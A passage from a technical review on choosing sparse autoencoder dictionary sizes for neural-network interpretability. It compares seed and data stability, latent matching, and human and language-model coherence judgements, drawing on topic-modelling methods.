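In the vision network InceptionV1, the neurons and SAE latents that detect curves each respond to a narrow range of orientations, and together they cover the full circle. Fel and colleagues trained a model whose basic unit is a block of up to 16 directions, and a single block covered every orientation. An SAE user would therefore count many curve features in the same network where Fel and colleagues count one. On DINOv3, blocks of two to four directions gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size they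 tried, from 4,096 to 32,768. As with the circles of weekdays and months, a larger SAE dictionary may only cover such concepts more finely.

Some sizes still work better than others, but there may be no correct $m$ for a criterion to find, only a size that describes the activations to a given accuracy with a given kind of component.

The simulations of Cai and colleagues suggest a way to check whether one of these criteria measures more than sample size, which is to apply it to growing subsets of the data. For an SAE, that might mean selecting a dictionary size with 100 million tokens, then 300 million, then a billion, and training each candidate to convergence. If the selected size levels off, it may reflect some structure in the activations, but if it keeps rising or is always the largest candidate, the criterion hasn't estimated a number of features.

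## Stability across seeds and data samples

Another way to test a model's size is to refit it several times and compare the results, which requires neither a likelihood nor a penalty. If a topic model with 20 topics produces the same 20 every time, they probably reflect something in the documents, whereas topics that change from run to run depend at least partly on chance. The runs can differ in their random seed, which sets the starting weights, or in the sample of data they use. Topic modellers often vary both, but most studies of SAEs have varied only the seed, so they don't measure how much a dictionary depends on the data.

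### Choosing K by agreement between topics

Greene, O'Callaghan and Cunningham, in *How Many Topics?* (2014), turned this idea into a procedure for choosing $K$:

1. Draw 100 random samples of the collection, each with 80% of the documents.
2. For each candidate $K$, fit a reference model to the whole collection and another model to each sample.
3. Pair each reference topic with a different topic from the sample's model, so that the total similarity of the pairs is as high as possible.
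4. Average the similarity over pairs and samples, and look for values of $K$ where this average peaks.

The similarity measure compares the topics' ranked lists of top terms. If $R_d$ and $S_d$ are the first $d$ terms of two lists, the score is the overlap averaged over every depth up to $t$:

$$\text{AJ}(R,S) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{d=1}^{t}\frac{|R_d \cap S_d|}{|R_d \cup S_d|}$$

The lists "bank, finance, money" and "finance, bank, economy" share no terms at depth 1, which scores 0. At depth 2 they contain the same two terms, which scores 1, and at depth 3 they share two of four distinct terms, which scores 0.5. The average of these scores is 0.5. If the other two pairs of topics in these models score 0.5 and 0.61, the models' agreement is the mean over the three pairs, 0.54. Identical models would score 1.

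Greene and colleagues tested the procedure on eight collections whose documents already had category labels. They used non-negative matrix factorisation with 20 terms per topic and tried every $K$ from 2 to 12.

| Collection | Labelled categories | K with high agreement |
|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 5 | 5 |
| BBC sport | 5 | 4, then 5 |
| Guardian, 2013 | 6 | 3 and 6 |
| Irish Times, 2013 | 7 | 2 and 7 |
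| New York Times, 1999 | 4 | low at 4 |
| New York Times, 2003 | 7 | 2, 4 and 7 |
| Wikipedia, broad categories | 6 | 2 and 4 |
| Wikipedia, narrow categories | 10 | 5 and 10 |

Agreement peaked at the labelled number of topics in six of the eight collections, but only BBC news had no other peak. Agreement at $K = 2$ usually came from one small, distinctive topic and one topic that covered everything else. In the 1999 New York Times articles, agreement was low at the labelled number because some runs split sport into baseball and basketball and others didn't. High agreement didn't guarantee good topics. The narrow Wikipedia collection scored 0.87 at $K = 5$, although one of the five topics was a jumble of leftover pages. The procedure is more convincing as a test of whether a collection has any topics at all, since 500 randomly generated documents produced no strong peak.

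### How a wrong number can be stable

Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál explained such results in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006). They studied algorithms that minimise an objective, such as k-means, which places $K$ centres so that the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre is as small as possible. With enough data, stability depends on whether the objective has a single best solution, which can have little to do with the number of clusters.

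A solution can be stable even when the number of groups is wrong. Suppose the data form three tight groups of equal size at 0, 1 and 10 on a line. With $K = 2$, every large sample gives the same solution, which merges the groups at 0 and 1 and keeps the group at 10 separate.

Suppose two large groups are spread evenly from −6 to −4 and from 4 to 6, and 0.1% of the points sit at 0. With $K = 3$, the correct number of groups, giving the small group its own centre leaves an average squared distance of about 0.33. Splitting a large group in two leaves only about 0.23, even though the small group is then far from any centre. Splitting either large group works equally well, so which one gets split changes from sample to sample.

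SAEs can also make the same mistake across seeds. In the earlier example with two correlated features and one active latent, a single tilted direction minimises the loss, so every seed should find roughly the same mixture. A latent that recurs across seeds is probably not an accident of the starting weights, but it may still be an artefact of the training objective.

### Matching the latents of two dictionaries

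SAE latents have no fixed order, so latent 17 in one run may correspond to latent 9,032 in another. The simplest way to compare two dictionaries is the mean maximum cosine similarity. For each direction $a_i$ in dictionary $A$, one finds the most similar direction in $B$ and averages the results:

$$\text{MMCS}(A,B) = \frac{1}{m_A}\sum_{i=1}^{m_A}\max_j \cos(a_i, b_j)$$

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge proposed judging dictionary size this way in 2022, reasoning that two dictionaries are likely to agree where both have found real features.

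The measure can hide duplication, because several latents in $A$ may have the same nearest neighbour in $B$. If $A$ contains (1, 0) and (0.98, 0.2), and $B$ contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), the maximum similarities are 1 and 0.98, for an average of 0.99. One-to-one matching allows each latent in $B$ only one partner, so the best pairing has similarities of 1 and 0.2, for an average of 0.6. The Hungarian algorithm, which Greene and colleagues also used to match topics, finds this pairing efficiently for small dictionaries. Its running time can grow with the cube of the dictionary size, which is a serious problem at 65,536 latents.

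Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, counted shared latents because an average similarity doesn't show how many latents recur. They matched encoder and decoder directions separately. A latent counts as shared if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. The sharing rate is the percentage of latents that are shared.

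A cosine similarity of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so matched latents can still differ considerably. But random directions in a space of several hundred dimensions almost never come this close, and the threshold roughly separates latents with similar meanings from the rest. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) had a language model rate the similarity of matched latents' automatic labels from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

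### Sharing rates and counts at different sizes

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on activations from a feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the seed differed. The two SAEs shared just 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Many of these latents were easy to interpret. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activations well. The latent paired with it in another run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and activated on fragments of longer words. Latents that recurred in more runs had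 better labels on average, but a user who trains one SAE will still miss interpretable latents that would have appeared with another seed.

The sharing rate fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents per input, and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs diverge with scale, and that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations rather than a universal list of the network's features.

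The falling percentage is only part of the picture. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs on text embeddings and reported matches between seeds at several sizes:

| Dictionary size | Latents matched in another seed | Sharing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the percentage of latents that matched fell by 37 points, but the number that matched rose 38-fold. Someone who chose the size with the highest percentage would pick the dictionary of 512 latents and miss more than 17,000 latents that recur.

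Peng and colleagues also varied the data, training SAEs on five different text distributions. Pairs of these SAEs shared 26% to 59% of their latents. Principal component analysis gives the same directions from any seed, but most pairs of datasets shared none of these directions, and no pair shared more than 15%. A method can therefore be perfectly stable across seeds but unstable across datasets. The SAE results fit the theory that a dictionary first learns the most common features in its training data, so two datasets should yield the same latents for features that are common in both.

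### What 96 seeds reveal about individual latents

A comparison of two runs says little about how often a particular latent would recur. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated this with 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, 64 of them active per token, and trained on a billion tokens in the same order. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7:

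$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{\text{number of other runs with a match for latent } i}{95}$$

They call a latent stable if this reappearance rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. The matching let several latents share a partner, but one-to-one matching gave almost the same results. The average reappearance rate was about 0.75. Many latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

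Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions far more than removing the unstable ones.

The two groups also had different kinds of labels. Unstable latents tended to respond to spelling patterns, such as words that begin with "Tro", while stable ones more often responded to phrases and grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. Given only the labels, GPT-5 distinguished stable from unstable latents with 88% accuracy on a balanced test of 100 latents.

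A control experiment supports checking stability as well as labels. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable latents disappeared, but automatic labels could still score well. A high-scoring label can therefore describe a pattern in the input text that the network never learned to represent, and comparing seeds can help detect this.

Gerasimov and colleagues then trained SAEs of three sizes on three language models. The table gives the percentage of stable latents, and the counts are that percentage multiplied by the dictionary size.

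| Model and layer | Stable at 16,384 | Stable at 32,768 | Stable at 65,536 | Count at 16,384 | Count at 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% | 36% | 39% | 5,600 | 25,400 |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 45% | 44% | 43% | 7,300 | 28,300 |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48% | 47% | 43% | 7,900 | 28,400 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42% | 56% | 63% | 6,900 | 41,500 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51% | 57% | 32% | 8,400 | 20,700 |
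| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 46% | 53% | 46% | 7,600 | 29,900 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 65% | 65% | 59% | 10,700 | 38,500 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 56% | 55% | 48% | 9,200 | 31,600 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68% | 63% | 51% | 11,200 | 33,400 |

From the smallest dictionary to the largest, the number of stable latents rose in all nine rows, but the percentage that were stable fell in seven, sometimes only slightly. Small differences in percentage may mean little, because another of their tables gives 52% instead of 45% for the smallest dictionary on layer 7 of GPT-2.

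Layer 7 of Pythia gives the only clear reason to be cautious about a larger dictionary. Doubling the dictionary from 32,768 to 65,536 latents added only about 2,100 stable latents, while the number of unstable latents rose from about 3,100 to 30,700. On layer 4 of the same model, the same doubling added about 23,300 stable latents. It isn't clear why the two layers differ so much. A training problem is as plausible as a limit on the number of features.

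### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

An unstable latent can still reflect real structure in the network. For example, a network may represent the days of the week in a plane, which an SAE can cover with many different sets of directions. If two seeds produce different sets, no single latent recurs, even though both dictionaries describe the same plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with different seeds on artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of the 100 true features, 80 had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the first 80 almost perfectly. Latents for the other 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25 across seeds, although the SAEs recovered much of the plane those features span.

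In GPT-2, unstable latents were also concentrated in fewer dimensions than stable ones. Their effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of directions occupies, was 59% to 65% of the full 768, compared with about 80% for equally large sets of stable latents. The main dimensions of the unstable latents in one run described the unstable latents in other runs well.

This is weaker evidence than the artificial data provide. A region of 450 to 500 dimensions is much bigger than a plane and could contain many unrelated features. Gerasimov and colleagues present the shared subspace as one possible mechanism and don't claim that it explains every unstable latent. Where it applies, changing the dictionary size is unlikely to make individual latents recur, and comparing groups of latents would be better.

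### Should consistency be a standard?

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should routinely report how consistent their SAEs are across runs. If latents change with the seed, other researchers can't easily replicate a circuit built from them, and the latents need new labels after every training run. Consistency also matters when a company publishes a dictionary trained on private data, because outsiders can't check the latents against that data.

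Song and colleagues measure stability by matching features one-to-one across runs and averaging the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. On Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and the best setting for each design, TopK SAEs scored 0.82. Some researchers doubt that SAEs can ever find a consistent set of features, but Song and colleagues argue that scores like this are already high enough to be useful. They also respond to the objection that a single run is good enough for exploration, arguing that claims about safety or causation need more than one run.

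A stronger objection is that a method can be consistent and still do its job badly. Gerasimov and colleagues found that L1-penalised SAEs were the most stable of the designs they tested, but left more variance unexplained:

| SAE type | Active latents | Stable | Unstable | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-penalised | 62 | 81% | 0.3% | 16.7% |
| L1-penalised | 91 | 76% | 0.6% | 14.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 62% | 5.3% | 13.8% |
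| TopK | 64 | 52% | 9.8% | 10.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 50% | 11.8% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 60% | 3.8% | 9.8% |

At about 60 active latents, the L1-penalised SAE left about 1.5 times as much variance unexplained as the TopK SAE. It nearly matched the reconstruction of a TopK SAE with 32 active latents, and was still more stable, but it needed almost three times as many active latents. Greater stability doesn't always require worse reconstruction. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn an activation threshold for each latent, matched the error of TopK SAEs with 80 active latents and had more stable latents.

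Tuning sparsity for stability alone can lead to too low an L0. In the table, the TopK SAEs became more stable as the number of active latents fell, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that too few active latents make an SAE mix features. The latents could therefore be reproducible and still mix features. Song and colleagues similarly warn that high consistency with poor reconstruction may mean that $k$ is too low.

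Song and colleagues found L1-penalised SAEs to be the least consistent, with a score of 0.47, but Paulo and Belrose and Gerasimov and colleagues found them more stable than TopK SAEs. Dead and rarely active latents probably explain much of the disagreement. Song and colleagues' L1-penalised SAEs had many such latents, and their score is an average over the whole dictionary, so latents that learned nothing lower it.

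### Consistency and the true number of features

If consistency were highest when the dictionary had exactly as many latents as there are features, it would be a direct guide to size. Song and colleagues tested this on artificial data:

| Latents | True features | Similarity between runs | Similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | about 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 160 | 80 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 80 | 800 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

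The matched case did best, which is encouraging, but it used different, simpler data, with 3 active features per example instead of 8. The gap in the second row also exists partly because the comparison with the true features uses only the 80 best-matching latents, while the comparison between runs averages over all 160.

The more serious problem is that real features vary widely in frequency. When Song and colleagues gave groups of artificial features different frequencies, a group that was twice as common received roughly 2.6 times as many latents. The same dictionary can therefore have too many latents for common features and too few for rare ones. In real SAEs, the rarest latents had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. A larger dictionary usually contains more rare latents, so its average consistency can fall even if it represents the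 common features as well as a smaller one does.

### Building a dictionary from recurring latents

A user can combine several runs instead of choosing one. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many SAEs, adding a latent only if its cosine similarity with every latent already in the pool was below 0.7. They then built a new SAE from the 16,384 latents with the highest reappearance rates and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

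The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents. It was slightly better at predicting labelled concepts from a single latent (0.673 against 0.656) and had better automatic labels (0.850 against 0.818), but it did slightly worse on two tests of removing specific information. A dictionary built from the least recurrent latents reconstructed much worse, even after the same brief training.

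A handful of source SAEs gave most of the benefit, so training 96 is unnecessary. Pooling still multiplies the compute needed for training, and it can't remove errors common to every run. Further training made some latents less reproducible, which suggests that directions specific to one run help reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues fixed the size of the new dictionary in advance. One could instead keep every latent above a chosen reappearance rate to set the size, but the result would still depend on the size of the source dictionaries.

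### How many reruns are enough

A few reruns say very little about any one latent. Suppose a latent reappears in 4 of 5 reruns. Its estimated reappearance rate is 0.8, but many true rates are compatible with this result. The lower end of an exact 95% interval is the rate $p$ at which 4 or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5%:

$$5p^4(1-p) + p^5 = 0.025, \qquad p \approx 0.28$$

The upper end is the rate at which 4 or fewer successes would have a probability of 2.5%:

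$$1 - p^5 = 0.025, \qquad p \approx 0.99$$

The latent might recur in fewer than a third of runs or in almost all of them. With 76 matches in 95 reruns, also 80%, the interval narrows to roughly 0.71 to 0.87.

Averages over a whole dictionary are much more precise than estimates for a single latent because they combine thousands of latents. Three seeds per dictionary size are enough for a rough comparison of sharing rates, but not for declaring a particular latent stable. Every dictionary size needs the same number of seeds, since "found in every rerun" becomes a stricter test as reruns are added. A latent with an 80% chance of appearing in any one rerun has a 64% chance of appearing in both of two reruns and a 33% chance of appearing in all of five.

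### Comparing sizes fairly

Training length can distort comparisons between dictionary sizes even when reconstruction seems to have stopped improving. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that matched the reference was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million. If every size gets the same number of tokens, the largest dictionary may have a low sharing rate because its latents need more training. Checking that the sharing rate has levelled off, as well as the error, would help rule this out.

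Latents that stop working can distort percentages in the other direction. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights to TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-70M. Among usable latents, the share that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But with 40 active latents per input, the number of usable latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number that recurred rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that the penalty mostly works by shrinking the dictionary, but they didn't train an ordinary SAE of the smaller size to check.

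For each size, a fair report gives the total number of latents, the number of live ones, the sharing rate among live latents and the number shared. It is also useful to calculate how many shared latents each increase in size adds. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the numbers of shared latents in dictionaries of size $m_1$ and $m_2$, the yield is

$$\frac{S_2 - S_1}{m_2 - m_1}$$

In the results from Peng and colleagues, the yield was 86% between 512 and 4,096 latents and 50% between 4,096 and 32,768. When calculated from stable latents instead of shared ones, the yield of the last doubling on layer 7 of Pythia was only 6%. A yield that low is a good reason to stop enlarging the dictionary, once longer training has failed to raise it. The right cut-off depends on the purpose, since someone looking for rare concepts may accept a yield of 20% that would be a waste of compute for someone else.

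The number of latents matched between runs shouldn't decide the dictionary size by itself, because it nearly always rises with size and may include duplicates and stable mixtures. One-to-one matching doesn't remove duplicates that occur in both runs, so the user should also look for close matches within each dictionary. Comparisons of only the top-ranked latents first need a correction for massive activations, which can make the top of the ranking irreproducible at any size. For the two most promising sizes, an extra run on a different sample of documents is worthwhile, because new seeds on the same text can't reveal which latents depend on that text's peculiarities.

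## Coherence judged by people and by language models

A latent can recur in every training run and still make no sense to anyone who reads the texts that activate it. Coherence is how well a judge thinks those texts, or the top words of a topic, belong together. Topic modellers first asked people to judge it, then used formulas instead, and now often use language models. SAE researchers turned to language models much sooner because their dictionaries are so large.

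### Finding the word that doesn't belong

In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) measured coherence with a task that has a right answer. In word intrusion, a person sees a topic's five most probable words mixed with one intruder and picks the word that doesn't belong. The intruder is improbable in this topic but probable in another, so people can't spot it just because it is rare. Among "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple". The topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder. One topic about legislation had "taxis" among its top words, and seven of eight people picked "taxis" instead of the real intruder.

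Topic intrusion tests whether the model assigns sensible topics to documents. A person reads a document's title and opening sentences, sees the document's three most probable topics under the model and one improbable topic, the intruder, and tries to pick the intruder. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the intruder's share of the document to the chosen topic's share, and the final score is the average over people. A perfect score is 0. If the intruder has a share of 0.01 and someone picks a topic with a share of 0.2, the answer scores $\ln(0.01/0.2) \approx -3$.

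Chang and colleagues fitted LDA, an older model called pLSI, and the correlated topic model to 8,447 New York Times articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics. The correlated topic model allows some topics to occur together more often than others. Eight people did each task. More topics improved the held-out likelihood of every model on both collections, but people tended to find fewer intruders as likelihood rose. The correlated topic model usually had the best likelihood, but its topics scored worst in the human tasks. Topic intrusion scores for LDA and pLSI hardly changed with the number of topics.

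This is a good reason not to choose $K$ by held-out fit alone, though each trend line is based on only three values of $K$. The test itself may explain part of the correlated topic model's poor result because, as Chang and colleagues point out, an intruder from a closely related topic is hard to spot. A model with many finely divided topics could score lower for the same reason, even if each topic makes sense by itself.

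### Scoring topics by word co-occurrence

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so researchers looked for scores they could compute from word counts. *Optimizing Semantic Coherence in Topic Models* (Mimno, Wallach and colleagues, 2011) proposed one that uses the training documents. For each pair of a topic's top words, it counts how many of the documents containing the higher-ranked word also contain the other.

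The usual choice today is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{NPMI}(w_i, w_j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(w_i, w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i, w_j)}$$

Each probability is the share of short windows of text in a large reference collection, such as Wikipedia, that contain a given word or pair of words. The windows are often ten words long. A pair scores 0 if its words occur together only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always occur together. A topic's score is the average over all pairs of its top words.

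Suppose the reference collection has 10,000 windows. "Striker" occurs in 100 of them and "league" in 200, so by chance they would occur together in 2. They occur together in 50, which is 25 times as often, and the NPMI is $\ln 25 / \ln 200 \approx 0.61$. The table gives two more invented pairs.

| Word pair | Windows with first word | Windows with second word | Windows with both | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
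| mayor, city | 500 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.35 |
| striker, league | 100 | 200 | 50 | 0.61 |
| basidia, hyphae | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.94 |

The pair with the highest score consists of technical terms for parts of fungi, which many readers won't know.

In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) found that this bias matters in practice. They reviewed 40 papers on neural topic models and found that all claimed better coherence, but none had asked people to judge it. They then compared LDA with two neural models on news and Wikipedia articles, with 50 topics per model and at least 15 people per topic. One of the neural models scored clearly highest on NPMI. People found its intruders fairly easily, but they rated the words in LDA's topics as more related. They were also familiar with the words in that neural model's topics only about 70% of the time, compared with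 over 90% for the other two models.

Hoyle and colleagues tested how often NPMI would mislead someone comparing models by repeatedly drawing two sets of 50 topics and treating them as rival models. Depending on the task and the reference collection, 31% to 48% of the significant differences in NPMI did not appear in people's judgements. A related score did better, but its error rate was still at least 19%.

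The tests with people have problems too. One topic from the New York Times included "bedroom", "taxes", "kitchen" and "broker". These words make sense together to anyone who knows the newspaper's property listings, but only 23% of people found the intruder.

Hoyle and colleagues used 50 topics throughout, so they did not measure how poorly NPMI works for choosing $K$. A bias toward obscure words is still a concern, because topics usually get narrower as their number grows. Coherence based on shared documents was also an unreliable guide to $K$ in simulations by Bystrov and colleagues.

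### Language models as judges of topics

In *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT the topics and tasks from Hoyle and colleagues' study. ChatGPT's ratings of word relatedness had a correlation of 0.59 with people's ratings, compared with 0.44 for the best version of NPMI. Because people disagreed with one another, the highest achievable correlation was about 0.65. On word intrusion, ChatGPT found 72% of the intruders and people found 71%, but often for different topics. Despite their similar average accuracy, they therefore disagreed about which topics were good, and the correlation between their results was only 0.36, slightly below NPMI's.

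Stammbach and colleagues also tested whether a language model could help choose $K$. They fitted LDA with 20 values of $K$, from 20 to 400, to summaries of legislative bills and to Wikipedia articles. Both collections had category labels, so the researchers could measure how well each model's topics matched the categories. ChatGPT's average rating of the topics' words did not track this measure.

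A method based on documents worked better. ChatGPT labelled each of the ten documents that belonged most strongly to a sampled topic, and the topic was scored by the purity of those labels. If eight of the ten documents get the label "health", the purity is 0.8. The bills had 21 categories, and both purity and the match with those categories were highest at 20 topics. The word ratings were highest at 100 topics, and the words in those topics also looked sensible.

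The bills are an easy test because Stammbach and colleagues developed their prompt on them, but purity also tracked the match on Wikipedia. The prompt specified whether labels should be broad or narrow and gave example categories. Changing these instructions changed the scores of the same topic models, so the chosen $K$ depends on the stated purpose.

The result suggests judging a latent by the texts that activate it as well as by whether its label sounds sensible. Yang, Zhao and colleagues make a similar argument about topic models in *LLM Reading Tea Leaves* and propose a score that covers both the topics and how the model represents documents.

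### Labels and intruders for SAE latents

The standard test for a latent is to write a label for it and see whether the label predicts when it activates. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, did this as follows:

1. Run the studied model on 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent activates.
2. Show a second language model 40 passages that activate the latent, each 32 tokens long with the activating tokens marked, and ask for a short label.
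3. Give the label to a judge model, along with 100 passages that activate the latent and 100 that don't.
4. Score the judge's accuracy, where guessing would give about 0.5.

They used two versions of the third step. In detection, the judge decides whether a passage activates the latent anywhere. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate it. The scores can differ sharply. The label for one latent described verbs that link a subject to additional information, and it scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. It identified the right kind of word but was too vague about the contexts. Fuzzing scores correlated more strongly with people's ratings of the labels (0.69) than detection scores did (0.59), but it makes sense to use both.

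A low score may mean that the label is bad even though the latent is coherent. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) avoids this problem by adapting word intrusion. The judge sees four passages that activate the latent and one that activates only other latents, and picks the odd one out. The four passages activate the latent about equally strongly, and all five have marked tokens so that the marks don't give the intruder away. A judge guessing at random would be right 20% of the time. A latent can pass this test even if nobody can describe it in a sentence.

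Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents from SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 65% of the time. A third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with theirs. This supports using a capable language model to rank latents, although the sample is small and the human judges were specialists. Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of the intruders, so almost every latent would look incoherent if it were the judge.

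### Scores at different dictionary sizes

Paulo and Belrose did not compare dictionary sizes, but Paulo and colleagues scored two public dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. The table gives median scores, with the range of the middle half of latents in brackets.

| Unit and label | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| 131,000 latents | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
| 16,000 latents | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) |
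| Neurons, counting only the 32 most active per token | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) | 0.59 (0.53–0.64) |
| Labels assigned at random | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |

An eightfold increase in dictionary size raised the scores by only 0.03 to 0.04, much less than the difference between SAE latents and neurons. This fits the results of McDougall and colleagues on Gemma 3 1B. Even a small increase can have several causes other than better latents.

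*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found that the more specific latents in its SAEs tended to have higher interpretation scores. A larger dictionary can therefore have a higher average score just because more of its latents are specific. Suppose broad latents score 0.70 and specific ones 0.80, whatever the dictionary size. A small dictionary with equal numbers of each averages 0.75, while a larger one in which four fifths of the latents are specific averages 0.78.

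The test also becomes too easy for narrow latents. Most latents are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random passage that doesn't activate a latent is usually about something unrelated. If a latent activates only on texts about Wimbledon, the label "tennis" will predict its activation almost perfectly, because few of the random passages mention tennis. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking some of the non-activating passages from latents with similar decoder directions. These might be passages about other tennis tournaments, where the label "tennis" would wrongly predict that the latent activates.

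Averages can leave out rare latents. In the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, about 30% of the latents in the larger dictionary activated no more than 200 times, and 15% never activated. In the smaller dictionary, only about 10% activated fewer than 200 times. Suppose a study skips these latents and finds averages of 0.76 for the larger dictionary and 0.73 for the smaller. If the skipped latents would have scored 0.50, the averages for the whole dictionaries are

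$$0.7 \times 0.76 + 0.3 \times 0.50 \approx 0.68, \qquad 0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.50 \approx 0.71$$

and the smaller dictionary does better. On text closer to the SAE's training data, however, only 15% of the larger dictionary's latents were this rare, which would raise its average to 0.72 and put it ahead again. The ranking of the two sizes can thus depend on which text the researcher happens to use.

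A latent's strongest examples make it look more coherent than it is. In Paulo and Belrose's test, people found the intruder 78% of the time when the passages activated the latent most strongly, compared with 65% overall. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based only on the strongest examples were concise and specific but failed on weaker activations. These labels had a median fuzzing score of 0.73, compared with 0.77 for labels based on examples of every strength. Testing them only on strong examples would have missed this failure. Judging latents by their strongest examples could also favour dictionaries that are too small, because a latent that mixes several features may seem to represent only one at its strongest activations.

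Duplicates score as well as the latents they copy. If a dictionary has five latents that score 0.9 and five that score 0.6, the average is 0.75. Adding a copy of each of the five good latents raises the average to 0.80 without covering anything new.

### Scores on networks with random weights

SAEs can get high scores even on untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. As a control, they also gave a trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so its input had no consistent meaning.

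They labelled 100 latents from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap was wider for small models, so automated scores do sometimes reflect training. In a check on Pythia-160M, the results were similar for dictionaries with 16 to 128 times as many latents as the activations have entries, so a larger dictionary does not help the scores separate trained models from random ones.

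A random network can still pass on a lot of structure from its input. Each token has a consistent embedding, and an SAE can learn latents that activate on one token or a few. Such latents are easy to label, but they reveal nothing the network has learned. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens by its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, over the passages that activate it most. A latent that activates only on "the" has an entropy of 0, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones in the trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and did not rise this way. A high interpretation score together with very low entropy suggests that a latent mostly detects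 particular tokens. Entropy alone doesn't measure meaning, since the control had high entropy throughout.

Scores rose with the size of the language model in every version, including the random ones, except the control. The SAEs always had 64 times as many latents as the activations had entries, so the dictionaries grew too, from 32,768 latents to 262,144. Heap and colleagues suspect that latents become more specific in larger SAEs, which makes the judge's task easier. The experiment can't separate the effect of dictionary size from that of model size. But if Heap and colleagues are right, a larger dictionary can score higher even when the network has learned nothing.

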